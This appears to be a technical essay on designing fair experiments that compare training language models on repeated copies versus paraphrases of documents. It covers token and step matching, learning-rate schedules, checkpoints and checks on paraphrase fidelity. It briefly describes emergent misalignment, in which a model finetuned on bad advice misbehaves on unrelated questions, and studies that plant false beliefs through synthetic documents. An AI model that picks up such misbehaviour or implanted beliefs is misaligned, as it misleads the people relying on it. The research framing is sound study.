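| Truncate paraphrases to 500 tokens | 2.0M / 2.0M | 400 / 340 | Missing endings |
| Drop 600 of the 3,600 paraphrases | 2.0M / 2.0M | 400 / 340 | Fewer exposures in the varied arm |
| Upsample the originals | 2.36M / 2.36M | 472 / 400 | More exposures and more repetition in the copies arm |
| Add general text to the copies arm | 2.0M / 2.36M | 400 / 400 | A smaller share of charter text in the copies arm |

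Of these, only a length limit deals with the cause. Yu and Xiong included a length constraint among the rewards when they trained their rephrasing model. Asking for an exact length works less well. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on such requests, and 23 of them scored below 60 for length, while the best scored 75.4. Newer models may do better, and an experimenter can also generate several candidates and keep one that is close enough to the target length. However, shorter candidates can leave out important details. A model shortening a text by seven tokens is likely to drop a phrase like "even if nobody would have noticed", and Article 4 loses part of its meaning without that phrase.

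Dropping whole paraphrases at random is better than truncating them. Truncation reduces exposures by just as much and also leaves thousands of texts that stop in the middle. *KItCAT* (2026), which tests ways of adding knowledge to models, similarly sampled at random from a pool of synthetic data until it reached the desired number of tokens. In the charter experiment, it would be better to sample within each source document, so that chance doesn't leave one document with nine paraphrases and another with five.

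Upsampling repeats the shorter arm's text until it fills the same token budget. It is popular because it needs no new text, but its effect on the comparison is hard to predict. The 72 extra exposures to Article 4 should help the copies arm, but the added repetition may harm it. Which effect is larger depends partly on the material. Li and colleagues kept the share of specialist text fixed but filled it with fewer unique tokens, repeated more often. Loss on mathematical text stayed fairly stable, but loss on encyclopedia text rose sharply beyond two repeats. The charter documents, with their dates and rules, may be closer to encyclopedia text.

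If the experiment already uses replay data, general text can make up the difference in token counts. Suppose each run lasts 4.72 million tokens. The varied arm gets 2.36 million tokens of charter text and 2.36 million of general text, while the copies arm gets 2.0 million of charter text and 2.72 million of general text. Total tokens and exposures match, but charter text is 50% of the varied arm's data and 42% of the copies arm's. The extra general text may also protect the copies arm from overfitting.

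For the charter, the best solution is to limit the length of the paraphrases and add general text to the copies arm. If the experimenter keeps only paraphrases within 5% of the source's length, the varied arm exceeds the copies arm by at most 90,000 tokens. Filling that gap leaves the charter's share at about 48% in the copies arm, compared with 50% in the varied arm. If the paraphrases already exist and can't be changed, the copies arm is worth running twice, once with upsampling and once with general text. If the varied arm beats both, its extra length probably isn't the reason.

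### Lee and colleagues' token-matched experiment

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues matched token counts by upsampling. They chose 36 documents published after the training data cutoff of their OLMo-2 models: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions of US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. They searched the training corpus for each title and for ten random sentences from each document, and found no matches. The documents total 210,888 tokens.

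Models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights each received 100 steps of continued pretraining. Each step used a batch of 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about a million tokens. Part of every batch was target material and the rest was general text. The source arm received the original documents at every step. The paraphrase arm rotated through the original and nine paraphrases. A mixed arm added auxiliary views to this rotation, with a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer entry in every batch. A fourth arm received only the auxiliary views.

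The auxiliary views added text, so Lee and colleagues upsampled the source and paraphrase arms until every arm had 41.12 million target tokens over the run. This step can reverse a conclusion, as a side experiment on the scientific papers and legal opinions shows. They added textbook chapters on background knowledge to the paraphrases and measured how much training raised the log-probability of the correct phrase in factual statements. Without token matching, the gain was 4.23 for paraphrases alone and 6.68 with the chapters. When the paraphrases alone were presented more often, to supply as many tokens as the mix with chapters, their gain rose to 7.35. For statements that required inference, adding chapters and repeating paraphrases worked about equally well, with gains of 3.97 and 3.95.

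Auxiliary views did better than that against matched controls. In the 32-billion-weight model, training on auxiliary views alone gave the highest accuracy on factual and inferential multiple-choice questions, while the mixed arm assigned the highest probability to the correct phrases. The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model in a setting meant to resemble real pretraining, where training resumed from an intermediate checkpoint with the original data stream and a larger batch. A log-probability closer to zero is better.

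| Training | Factual log-probability | Factual accuracy | Inference log-probability | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Sources | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Sources and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| The same plus auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

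When token counts were matched, paraphrases did no better than copies in this experiment. Lee and colleagues found a benefit only with smaller batches. Auxiliary views raised accuracy on inference questions by more than 7 points. The model trained only on auxiliary views was, as expected, worse than the others at completing factual statements with the source's own phrases, but it answered more factual questions correctly than any other model.

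The smallest model gained little from auxiliary views, but an advantage appeared at 7 billion weights and grew with model size. Adding these views to the paraphrases also raised accuracy in five models from other families or generations, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions.

However, upsampling had made the control arms more repetitive. Lee and colleagues report that halving the auxiliary text and the matching upsampling reduced the target tokens from 41.12 million to 32.07 million, so removing the upsampling should leave about 23 million. By that estimate, the fully upsampled source arm presented each document about 180 times instead of 100, and auxiliary views might have scored higher only because the controls overfitted. To test this, they repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight model with half the upsampling and with none. In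 the version without upsampling, auxiliary views replaced some or all of the document text instead of adding to it. The scores are each arm's best accuracy during training.

| Training | Factual, half upsampling | Inference, half upsampling | Factual, no upsampling | Inference, no upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 39.9% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.1% |
| Sources and nine paraphrases | 40.3% | 44.8% | 38.9% | 41.5% |
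| The same plus auxiliary views | 40.7% | 45.9% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Auxiliary views only | 41.3% | 49.2% | 39.9% | 46.5% |

Auxiliary views alone still beat paraphrases on inference by 4.4 points with half the upsampling and by 5.0 points with none, so duplication in the controls can't explain that result. The evidence for adding auxiliary views to paraphrases is much weaker. The inference test has 322 questions, so the mixed arm's lead of 0.9 points without upsampling is only three questions. The differences between paraphrases and copies are similarly small, with paraphrases ahead by about four questions in one version and copies ahead by about two in the other.

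Lee and colleagues also note that the source arm never improved when they reduced duplication, but the arm lost target text at the same time, so this doesn't show that duplication was harmless. In a separate comparison, the fully upsampled paraphrase arm reached a best factual accuracy of 37.7%, lower than with half the upsampling or with none. If those runs are comparable, upsampling lowered the control's accuracy, and that drop accounts for part of the factual gain from auxiliary views at full allocation.

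This experiment also matched token counts without matching exposures. The answer phrases for the factual questions occurred 0.39 times per thousand tokens in the sources, 0.22 times in the paraphrases and 0.11 times in the auxiliary views. These counts miss reworded statements, which are also exposures, so they understate how often the rewritten texts gave the facts. Nobody counted every statement of the facts, so the experiment can show that auxiliary views were a better use of a fixed number of tokens, but not how much each exposure taught.

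The same problem came up within the auxiliary-view arms when Lee and colleagues compared models as writers. Each writer produced between 0.35 and 1.10 million words, so filling the same token budget took about three times as many repeats of the smallest set as of the largest. Lee and colleagues compared the trained models at their best point during training to limit the effect of overfitting. Factual accuracy still correlated with the amount of text the writer had produced (r = 0.68 across eleven sets), even though all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

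## Matching optimiser steps, batch size, learning rate and regularisation

Two arms trained on the same number of tokens can still get different amounts of training, because a model's weights change once per optimiser step, however many tokens the batch contains. In the naive experiment, each batch held 16 charter documents. Suppose the experimenter instead packs the documents into 4,096-token sequences and puts four in each batch, so that each step processes 16,384 tokens. Ten copies of the originals come to 2.0 million tokens, or 122 steps. With 600-token paraphrases, the varied arm comes to 2.36 million tokens, or 144 steps, so its weights update 22 more times.

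### From tokens to steps

Most language models are trained with AdamW or a similar optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's gradient, which measures how changing that weight would affect the loss, by a running average of the gradient's recent size. How far each step moves the weights therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the amount of text in the batch. If one arm of an experiment spreads the same text over more steps at the same learning rate, its weights can move further.

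This can happen even when the token totals match exactly. Suppose both arms have 2.0 million tokens, but the software reads a 200,000-token file ten times for the copies arm and a 2.0-million-token file once for the varied arm. Each pass over the small file fills 12 batches and leaves 3,392 tokens over. If the software trains on the leftovers as a separate batch, the copies arm takes 130 steps and the varied arm takes 123, and each token in the copies arm's leftover batches carries almost five times its usual weight in the loss. If the software discards the leftovers, the copies arm takes 120 steps and the varied arm takes 122, and the copies arm loses about 34,000 tokens over the ten passes.

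Writing all ten passes into one file, one after the other, avoids the problem because each arm then runs for a single epoch. Keeping the paraphrases within 5% of the source length and filling the gap with general text, as recommended above, gives both arms about 4.18 million tokens in total and 255 steps.

### Learning-rate schedules

The sum of the learning rate over all steps is a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. If the rate starts at a peak η and declines linearly to zero over S steps, the rate at step t is η(1 − t/S), where t runs from 0 to S − 1. The sum is

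$$\sum_{t=0}^{S-1} \eta\left(1-\frac{t}{S}\right) = \eta\left(S-\frac{S-1}{2}\right) = \frac{\eta(S+1)}{2} \approx \frac{\eta S}{2}$$

Over S steps with peak learning rate η, the per-step learning rates sum to ηS under a constant schedule and half that under linear decay to zero. A linear warm-up before the decay doesn't change the sum, because the rate also averages half its peak during warm-up. For the charter arms, the sums are about 61η over 122 steps and 72η over 144.

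When Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) went from one epoch to several in *BLOCK-EM*, they changed the learning rate schedule so that the rates still added up to about the same total over the first epoch. They study emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned to give bad advice in one field starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In their single-epoch runs, the learning rate fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. In their multi-epoch runs, it stayed at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. With 5,900 examples and batches of 64, an epoch takes about 92 steps, so the rates add up to about 0.0035 over the first epoch in both cases. If they had stretched the linear decline over two epochs, the rate would have averaged three quarters of its peak during the first epoch, and the sum would have been 50% higher than in a single-epoch run.

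The same problem arises if an experimenter trains on ten copies and uses the checkpoint after the first pass as the "originals once" arm. The learning rate averages 95% of its peak during the first tenth of a linear decline, but 50% over a separate run of one pass. Measured by summed learning rate, the checkpoint has therefore had almost twice as much training as the arm it stands in for. A separate run of only 12 steps would end before a 20-step warm-up finished. The optional sixth arm described earlier, which trains on the originals once among unrelated documents, avoids both problems because it keeps the full-length schedule.

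Other mistakes come from schedules that count epochs instead of steps. The table assumes that each arm has 2.0 million tokens, except in the last row, and that the software treats the copies arm as ten epochs and the varied arm as one.

| Mistake | Summed rate, copies | Summed rate, varied |
|---|---|---|
| The rate halves after every epoch | 24η | 122η |
| The rate declines to zero over a fixed 12 steps, the length of the short file, in the copies arm only | 6η | 61η |
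| The linear decline restarts every epoch | 61η, with nine returns to the peak | 61η, in one decline |
| The experimenter stops a 144-step varied run at step 122 | 61η | 70η, with the rate still at 15% of its peak |

The last mistake, stopping the varied arm early, matches the number of steps but gives that arm 15% more summed learning rate than the copies arm. The varied arm also misses the end of the learning rate's decline, when small steps usually lower the loss further. It's better to fix the number of steps first, compute the schedule from that number, and record the learning rate at every step of every run, because a plot of the recorded rates shows all four mistakes.

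Matching the summed learning rate is not enough, as the restarting schedule shows. Li and colleagues trained models on repeated text, using either a constant learning rate or one that began to decay at the start of training or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. The earlier the decay began, the fewer repeats the models tolerated before their loss on new text rose, and models with a constant rate tolerated the most. If the rate fell linearly to zero, the models that tolerated the fewest repeats also had the smallest summed rate, so the total movement of the weights can't explain the rise in loss. Li and colleagues suggest that a model fits repeated samples more closely when the rate is low, while the noise of larger steps works against memorising details. A schedule that is identical in every arm can therefore still do more harm in the arms that train on repeated text.

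### Two studies that seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues point out that two earlier studies report conflicting effects of paraphrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording and reordering helped greatly. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse. The two experiments differ in almost every training setting.

Allen-Zhu and Li built each biography from six sentences, each giving one fact about the person, such as their birth date, university or employer. They drew each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one fixed biography per person could recite it but answered few questions about it, regardless of model size, length of pretraining or finetuning settings.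 Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity and found that these models had spread the facts across all the words of the biography, while models trained on varied biographies had attached them to the person's name, which is all that a question provides.

However, copies were enough when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for finetuning. Accuracy on the other half of the people was then 86.6% with a single biography each. The weakness of copies in this experiment therefore depended partly on when the models were first trained on questions.

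Chang and colleagues continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with the original data and optimiser state. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of fictional things, such as a government of Mars. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with these descriptions, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time. After ten exposures, they continued with ordinary data. At each step, they measured the log-probability of the correct phrase in sentences copied from a description, in reworded sentences, and in sentences that required combining several statements.

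Their results are milder than the summary by Lee and colleagues suggests, since the early lead of copies had faded by step 2,000. The gains from copies also did not always fade faster than those from paraphrases. In a model trained on 500 billion tokens, gains on the sentences that combined statements faded at a rate of 0.20 after copies and 0.15 after paraphrases. In a later version, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the rates were 0.16 after copies and 0.19 after paraphrases.

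The exposures weren't equal either. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase "clearly and concisely", and the sample paraphrase in their paper is over a third shorter than its source. It omits the statement that the government acted for the wellbeing of Mars's inhabitants, although two of the sample test sentences test exactly that phrase. If other paraphrases have similar gaps, some of the early advantage of copies came from the fact that they stated more of the facts.

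| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained models, mostly 124 or 302 million weights | Partly pretrained models, 1 or 7 billion weights |
| Tokens per step | About 49,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Text in each batch | Biographies only | Almost entirely general text |
| Kind of variation | Templates and sentence order | Free paraphrase |
| Test | Exact answers to questions after finetuning | Log-probability of a phrase, without finetuning |

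Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size, but given the table, it could also come from the number of exposures or from what the models had learned beforehand. Chang and colleagues showed each description only ten times, and copies may do little harm that early. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also made it easier for a model to answer questions about people with only one biography. A model pretrained on the web has seen many real people described in different ways, so it may store new facts in an accessible way even when it learns them from copies. I find these explanations at least as plausible as batch size, which may still contribute.

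### The batch-size experiment

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by training on six of their documents with different batch sizes. Every batch contained these documents, and general text filled the rest. The small-batch result described earlier came from batches of 64 sequences. In that result, copies helped with inference for about 20 exposures before performance collapsed, and paraphrases helped until about 40.

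The copies became less harmful as batch size increased. At 256 sequences per batch, they worked nearly as well on inference as the paraphrases, whose results hardly changed with batch size. On factual statements, paraphrases helped models with 7 billion weights or more at small batch sizes, but at 256 the copies worked better for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. Paraphrasing was slightly harmful for the 1-billion-weight model.

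The experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of general text, because the documents took up a fixed number of tokens and a larger batch therefore contained more general text per exposure. If the six documents were of average length for the collection, they made up about 13% of the text in a batch of 64 sequences and 3% in a batch of 256. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional general text suppresses overfitting. An experimenter could test this by keeping the batch at 64 sequences and inserting the documents only at every fourth step, so that each exposure came with about as much general text as in a batch of 256. If copies still collapsed after about 20 exposures, batch size would be the better explanation.

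Chang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that batch size matters. They repeated their training with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Their sequences were half as long as Lee and colleagues', so these batches contained as many tokens as Lee and colleagues' batches of 64. With the smaller batches, each exposure raised the probability of the facts more, but the models forgot faster, especially on sentences that combined several statements. This comparison also changed the amount of general text per step, and Chang and colleagues note that they didn't study a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

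Six documents are enough to show that a collapse this large can happen, but too few to set thresholds at 20 exposures, 40 exposures or 256 sequences, which could easily change with other documents or another learning rate. The default settings use one random seed, so the results may also reflect luck in the order of the data. Having many test questions helps less than it seems to, because scores on questions about the same document tend to rise and fall together. If paraphrases had no effect and each document were equally likely to favour either arm, all six would favour paraphrases 1.6% of the time, and at least five would 11% of the time. The small reversal on factual statements at 256 sequences is therefore weak evidence that paraphrases do harm.

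The finding that paraphrases don't help in large batches has better support. The pretraining-like run described earlier used all 36 documents and 1,024 sequences per batch, the same number of tokens per step as in the main experiment by Chang and colleagues. Neither arm had a consistent advantage in that run.

The charter experiment, at 16,384 tokens per step, is much closer to the small-batch end. The experimenter can't just enlarge the batch, because the charter's 2.0 million tokens would fill fewer than eight batches of 262,144 tokens. Keeping 122 steps at that size would take 32 million tokens, of which the charter would supply about 6%. The rest would be general text, so the run would test a larger batch and a larger share of general text together. At least the main comparison is worth repeating in such a run, because a benefit that appears only without much general text may disappear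 in a developer's real training mixture.

### Weight decay and learning rate

The same batch size, learning rate or amount of regularisation can suit one arm better than another. Regularisation is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) show in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* how much weight decay can matter when text is repeated. They trained models with 12.6 billion weights on 252 billion tokens of filtered web text, using one, two, five or ten passes over correspondingly smaller datasets, and varied the weight decay. The scores are normalised averages over 22 tasks.

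| Passes | Default weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At the default weight decay, ten passes scored 0.061 below one pass. With the best weight decay for each, the difference was 0.027, so more than half of the apparent harm from repetition came from using a weight decay that suited fresh text. The adjustment also changed a practical conclusion, because with suitable weight decay, ten passes over the filtered text beat one pass over the collection it came from, which was ten times as large and less strictly filtered.

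Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes that means a factor of about 3.2, but doubling worked better than tripling in their results, so the rule is only a starting point. They didn't test paraphrases. An arm with ten paraphrases repeats its content but not its wording, and its best weight decay could be anywhere between the best values for fresh text and for copies.

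For the charter experiment, however, changing the weight decay would achieve almost nothing. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the current learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Over a whole run, the weights therefore shrink by a factor of about

$$\exp\left(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\right)$$

apart from the changes that the data cause. The default settings used by Lee and colleagues include a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. With linear decay over 122 steps, the rates add up to 0.00244 and the weights shrink by 0.024%. Doubling the weight decay would make that 0.049%. Weight decay needs a long run or a high learning rate to have much effect, so in a short one the experimenter should concentrate on the learning rate, the number of passes and the share of general text.

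A lower learning rate may help the copies arm because the model then takes longer to memorise the exact wording. Lee and colleagues tested peak learning rates of 2, 4 and 8 × 10⁻⁵ on a 7-billion-weight model, and the advantage of 49 paraphrases over copies grew with the learning rate on every measure. Two experimenters with the same texts could therefore report quite different benefits if one used a rate four times as high. But a lower rate may not always help. When Li and colleagues varied the schedule, spending more of the training at a low rate made repetition more harmful. Lowering the peak and starting the decay earlier are different changes, but both reduce the rate, and it's hard to predict whether the benefit or the harm will be stronger in a new experiment.

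### Shared settings or separate tuning

The experimenter can use the same settings for every arm or tune each arm separately. Shared settings ensure that only the text differs, but the result applies only to those settings, which were often chosen for ordinary training on text that doesn't repeat. Separate tuning shows how the arms compare when each has suitable settings, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. The invented scores below show how the two approaches can differ.

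| Peak learning rate | Original ten times | Original plus nine paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 46% | 51% | 5 points |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51% | 58% | 7 points |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 56% | 20 points |

The difference between the arms is 15 points when both use a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, but 9 points when each uses its best rate. The varied arm does better at every learning rate in the table, though the size of its advantage depends on which rates are compared. Publishing the whole table is better than reporting only one of these differences, and it takes only eight runs.

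Separate tuning is fair only if each arm gets the same number of attempts. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the settings make no difference. On average, the best of four runs will score 2.1 points above the true score, and the best of twelve 3.3 points above. An experimenter who tries twelve settings for the paraphrases, because that arm is more interesting, and four for the copies gives the paraphrases an average advantage of 1.2 points from chance alone.

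Even with equal budgets, the winning scores overestimate how well the chosen settings perform. The experimenter should pick the settings using one set of questions, then retrain at those settings with new random seeds and score the new models on a different set. If the copies arm does best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, an even lower rate might be better, and every arm should also be run at that lower rate.

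For the charter, I'd use the same schedule, batch size and number of steps in every arm, and tune only the peak learning rate, trying the same four values in each. Tuning everything separately could leave the copies arm with fewer passes or more general text, and the arms would then differ in exposures.

### Which checkpoint to compare

Training curves can cross, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which arm performs better. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data. Its facts are 100 pairs of tokens, and its contexts are ten templates that differ in the statistical pattern of the surrounding tokens, the position of the fact, or both. The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. Each fact appears about equally often at every diversity level. The paper tests whether very small models trained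 on this data can complete a fact in a template where that fact did not appear during training.

After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best results. The high-diversity models were still improving at 4,000 steps, and by 16,000 they had overtaken the low-diversity ones. An experimenter who stopped at 3,000 steps would have concluded that high diversity hurts performance. Models with very low diversity still did poorly after more training, except when the fact always appeared in the same position.

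These models are tiny, and putting a fact in another template is a much simpler change than paraphrasing it, so their step counts can't be applied to the charter experiment. But Behnia and colleagues also found a pattern that helps diagnose failures. Models that failed in new templates because of low diversity still completed the facts almost perfectly in familiar ones. When high-diversity models did badly in new templates, they did about as badly in familiar ones, which suggests that they needed more training. The charter experimenter can test each model on sentences from its own training text and on new wordings. If the varied arm does poorly on both, the run was probably too short for a fair comparison.

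There are three common ways to choose a checkpoint. The first is to use the final checkpoint, which is simple and prevents picking a favourable moment after seeing the results. However, it can exaggerate the benefit of paraphrases when the copies arm has already started to overfit. In the small-batch experiment by Lee and colleagues, the difference at 40 exposures combines slower learning after 20 exposures with real damage, which a developer would have avoided by stopping earlier.

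Comparing each arm at its best checkpoint removes that penalty but introduces the same selection problem as tuning. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, and an arm with more saved checkpoints has more chances at a lucky score. The experimenter needs to choose checkpoints using questions separate from those in the final comparison, and to have the same number of checkpoints in each arm. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from the end of a shorter run. Halfway through a linear decline to zero, the learning rate is still at half its peak, although the steps so far account for three quarters of its sum over the full run.

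The best evidence is the whole curve of each arm's results over training. For the charter, the experimenter could save a checkpoint after each of the ten passes and name the final one as the main result before training starts. If the varied arm is ahead from the third pass to the tenth, the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. To find out how well each arm would do with fewer passes, the experimenter could hold the learning rate constant after the warm-up, then branch off from several checkpoints and quickly lower the rate to zero in each branch. Each branch would be a complete run of a different length, and the constant-rate training would not have to be repeated.

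The curve should also continue beyond the last exposure. Chang and colleagues would have reported a clear advantage for copies if they had stopped measuring just after the tenth injection. After the charter text runs out, the experimenter can train every arm on the same general text for another hundred steps and test again. The learning rate must stay above zero during those steps, or the weights won't change and the second test will repeat the first.

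## Writing paraphrases and checking that the meaning survived

The charter experiment assumes that a document and its nine paraphrases all state the same things. But the paraphrasing model drops some statements, adds others and alters a few, which is called semantic drift. Drift usually puts the varied arm at a disadvantage, which can hide a real benefit of varied wording. The model may also improve the texts in ways unrelated to variety, which can make varied wording look more helpful than it is.

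### Listing the statements and writing the paraphrases

Before any rewriting, the experimenter should list what each source document states, in units small enough that a paraphrase either keeps or loses each one. Article 4 is too large to be one unit, because it contains at least five statements:

1. The rule applies to the AI assistants that run the catalogues.
2. It covers mistakes in an assistant's own earlier work.
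3. Reporting is compulsory.
4. The assistant must report before going on.
5. The rule holds even if nobody would have noticed the mistake.

A checker who asks only whether a paraphrase mentions Article 4 will accept one that keeps four of these. A language model can draft the lists for all 400 documents, but a person should read at least the 40 lists that include Article 4, because every later check depends on them.

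Based on this list, the instructions should require the paraphrasing model to keep every statement, add none, stay within 5% of the source's length, and leave names, dates and quotations unchanged. Lee and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each field. The legal version protected citations, party names and terms of art, and the medical version protected doses, timelines and test results. For the charter, the instructions should protect words that set the force and limits of a rule, such as "must", "unless" and "even if". Keeping them fixed would remove variety from the sentences that matter most, so it's better to give the model a list of acceptable equivalents, such as "has to" and "is required to" for "must".

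Telling a model to preserve the meaning of a text makes changes in meaning less common but doesn't prevent them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. A judge model compared how certain each sentence and its paraphrase sounded. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty unchanged lowered the average rate from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the increases and decreases in certainty.

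These rates include slight shifts that many readers would miss. The human raters who checked the judge often disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the raters' average opinion more closely than a typical rater did. So 40% is a poor estimate of how many paraphrases are wrong, but it shows that paraphrases need checking even when the instructions ask for the meaning to be preserved.

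Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, does not reliably reduce distortion either. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that a lower temperature reduced distortion when models repeatedly processed the same text, mainly by translating it. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty when they removed the randomness altogether.

### How losses add up

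Suppose each act of paraphrasing keeps a given statement with probability 0.95. If the model writes all nine paraphrases directly from the source, the expected number of exposures per document, counting the original, is

$$1 + 9 \times 0.95 = 9.55$$

If it writes them in a chain, each from the one before, a statement that disappears stays lost, and the expected number is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} 0.95^k = \frac{1-0.95^{10}}{1-0.95} \approx 8.0$$

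The last paraphrase in the chain has a 63% chance of containing the statement. Across the 40 documents that state Article 4, the copies arm gets 400 exposures to the statement, the direct paraphrasing arm about 382 and the chain arm about 321.

The chain calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, which may not be true. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For sentences from radiology reports, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs that sounded more certain than the source rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. Paraphrasing the original directly each time avoids the need for this assumption and takes the same amount of compute.

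An average of 95% can also hide a statement that rarely survives. Suppose a document has ten statements, and every paraphrase keeps nine of them but has only a 50% chance of keeping the tenth. The average is still 95%, but the tenth statement gets 5.5 exposures with direct paraphrasing and 2.0 in a chain. That statement is probably a qualification, since a sentence reads smoothly without one. The experimenter should therefore report how often each tested statement survives.

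Altering a statement is worse than omitting it, because the altered version contradicts the other documents. If 5% of the 360 paraphrases turn Article 4 into a recommendation, the varied arm contains 382 documents that make reporting compulsory and 18 that make it optional, while the copies arm has no conflict. Slocum and colleagues give some evidence that such inconsistency matters. They had Claude revise poor synthetic documents, which partly contradicted the description of the false world, supported the false fact only vaguely and had placeholders instead of names. Revising for consistency or for more direct support of the false fact made the trained model believe it considerably more. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

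For the charter, this suggests putting more effort into checking statements than into making paraphrased letters look like real ones. But a reviser who aims for direct support may state a rule more often or more forcefully than the source does, which would break the match between the arms. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision strengthened belief, while a second did not strengthen it further and may have weakened it slightly.

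### Checking the paraphrases

One text entails another if anybody who accepts the first must also accept the second. A faithful paraphrase entails every statement on the source's list, so nothing is missing, and the source entails everything in the paraphrase, so nothing is new. For example, a paraphrase might say "An assistant must report any mistake in the catalogue before going on, even one that nobody would have noticed." This covers the assistant's own mistakes, so a check for omissions finds nothing missing. But the source doesn't entail it, because Article 4 doesn't require assistants to report other people's mistakes.

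Simpler measures can find the crudest errors first. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applied four of them to 91,953 rewritten abstracts: the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the share of numerals kept, the share of capitalised terms kept, and the ratio of lengths. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but lost some numerals and capitalised terms. The losses varied with the version of the rewriting model, which is a good reason to write all the paraphrases with a single version. For the charter, these measures would catch a missing date but not a change from "must" to "may", which would barely affect the similarity of embeddings and leave the other three unchanged.

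A judge model can check each statement when there are too many for people to check. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), a judge compares each rewritten passage with its source for lost content, factual errors and surface noise, and writes specific instructions for the next attempt. People who reviewed a sample agreed with over 83% of the judges' verdicts.

Even a better judge rejects many sound paraphrases when most paraphrases are sound. Suppose 5% of the 3,600 charter paraphrases are faulty, and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It rejects 162 of the 180 faulty paraphrases and 342 of the 3,420 sound ones. The share of faulty paraphrases among those kept falls from 5% to 0.6%, but about two thirds of the rejected paraphrases are sound.

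People should then read a sample that includes texts the judge accepted, because reading only the flagged texts shows how often the judge raises false alarms but not how many errors it misses. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 rewritten medical texts, in which a judge flagged invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relations. The researchers read every text flagged for invented facts. Most of the flags were correct, and the rest were errors by the judge. They also found tentative claims that the rewriting model had made confident, and a prescribing guideline whose meaning it had reversed.

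If a reader checks 100 randomly chosen paraphrases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 paraphrases without an error. For the charter, one person can read the relevant passage in all 360 paraphrases that should state Article 4, the most important rule, which removes the sampling uncertainty for that rule.

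### Filtering without favouring an arm

Discarding faulty paraphrases can itself create a difference between the arms. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of ordinary charter paraphrases but 40% of those that state Article 4, because a paraphrase can get any of the article's five parts wrong. If the experimenter deletes the rejected texts, the varied arm has 40 originals and 216 paraphrases that state the article, for 256 exposures instead of 400. Other statements keep about 91% of their exposures. The copies arm keeps all 400 exposures to Article 4, which puts the varied arm at a disadvantage on the rule that the experiment tests.

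A better procedure is to replace each rejected paraphrase with a new attempt at the same source. If a document still doesn't have nine acceptable paraphrases after, say, 30 attempts, the experimenter drops it from every arm, including the one with copies. The results then apply only to documents that the model can paraphrase faithfully, so the experimenter should report how many documents were dropped and what they contained.

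Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) dealt with unequal rejection rates similarly in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They generated 15 or 16 paraphrases of each ordinary sentence but 50 of each sentence that clashed with the paraphrasing model's instructions, because more paraphrases of the clashing sentences failed the check. When choosing training examples, they took one passing paraphrase of every sentence before taking a second of any.

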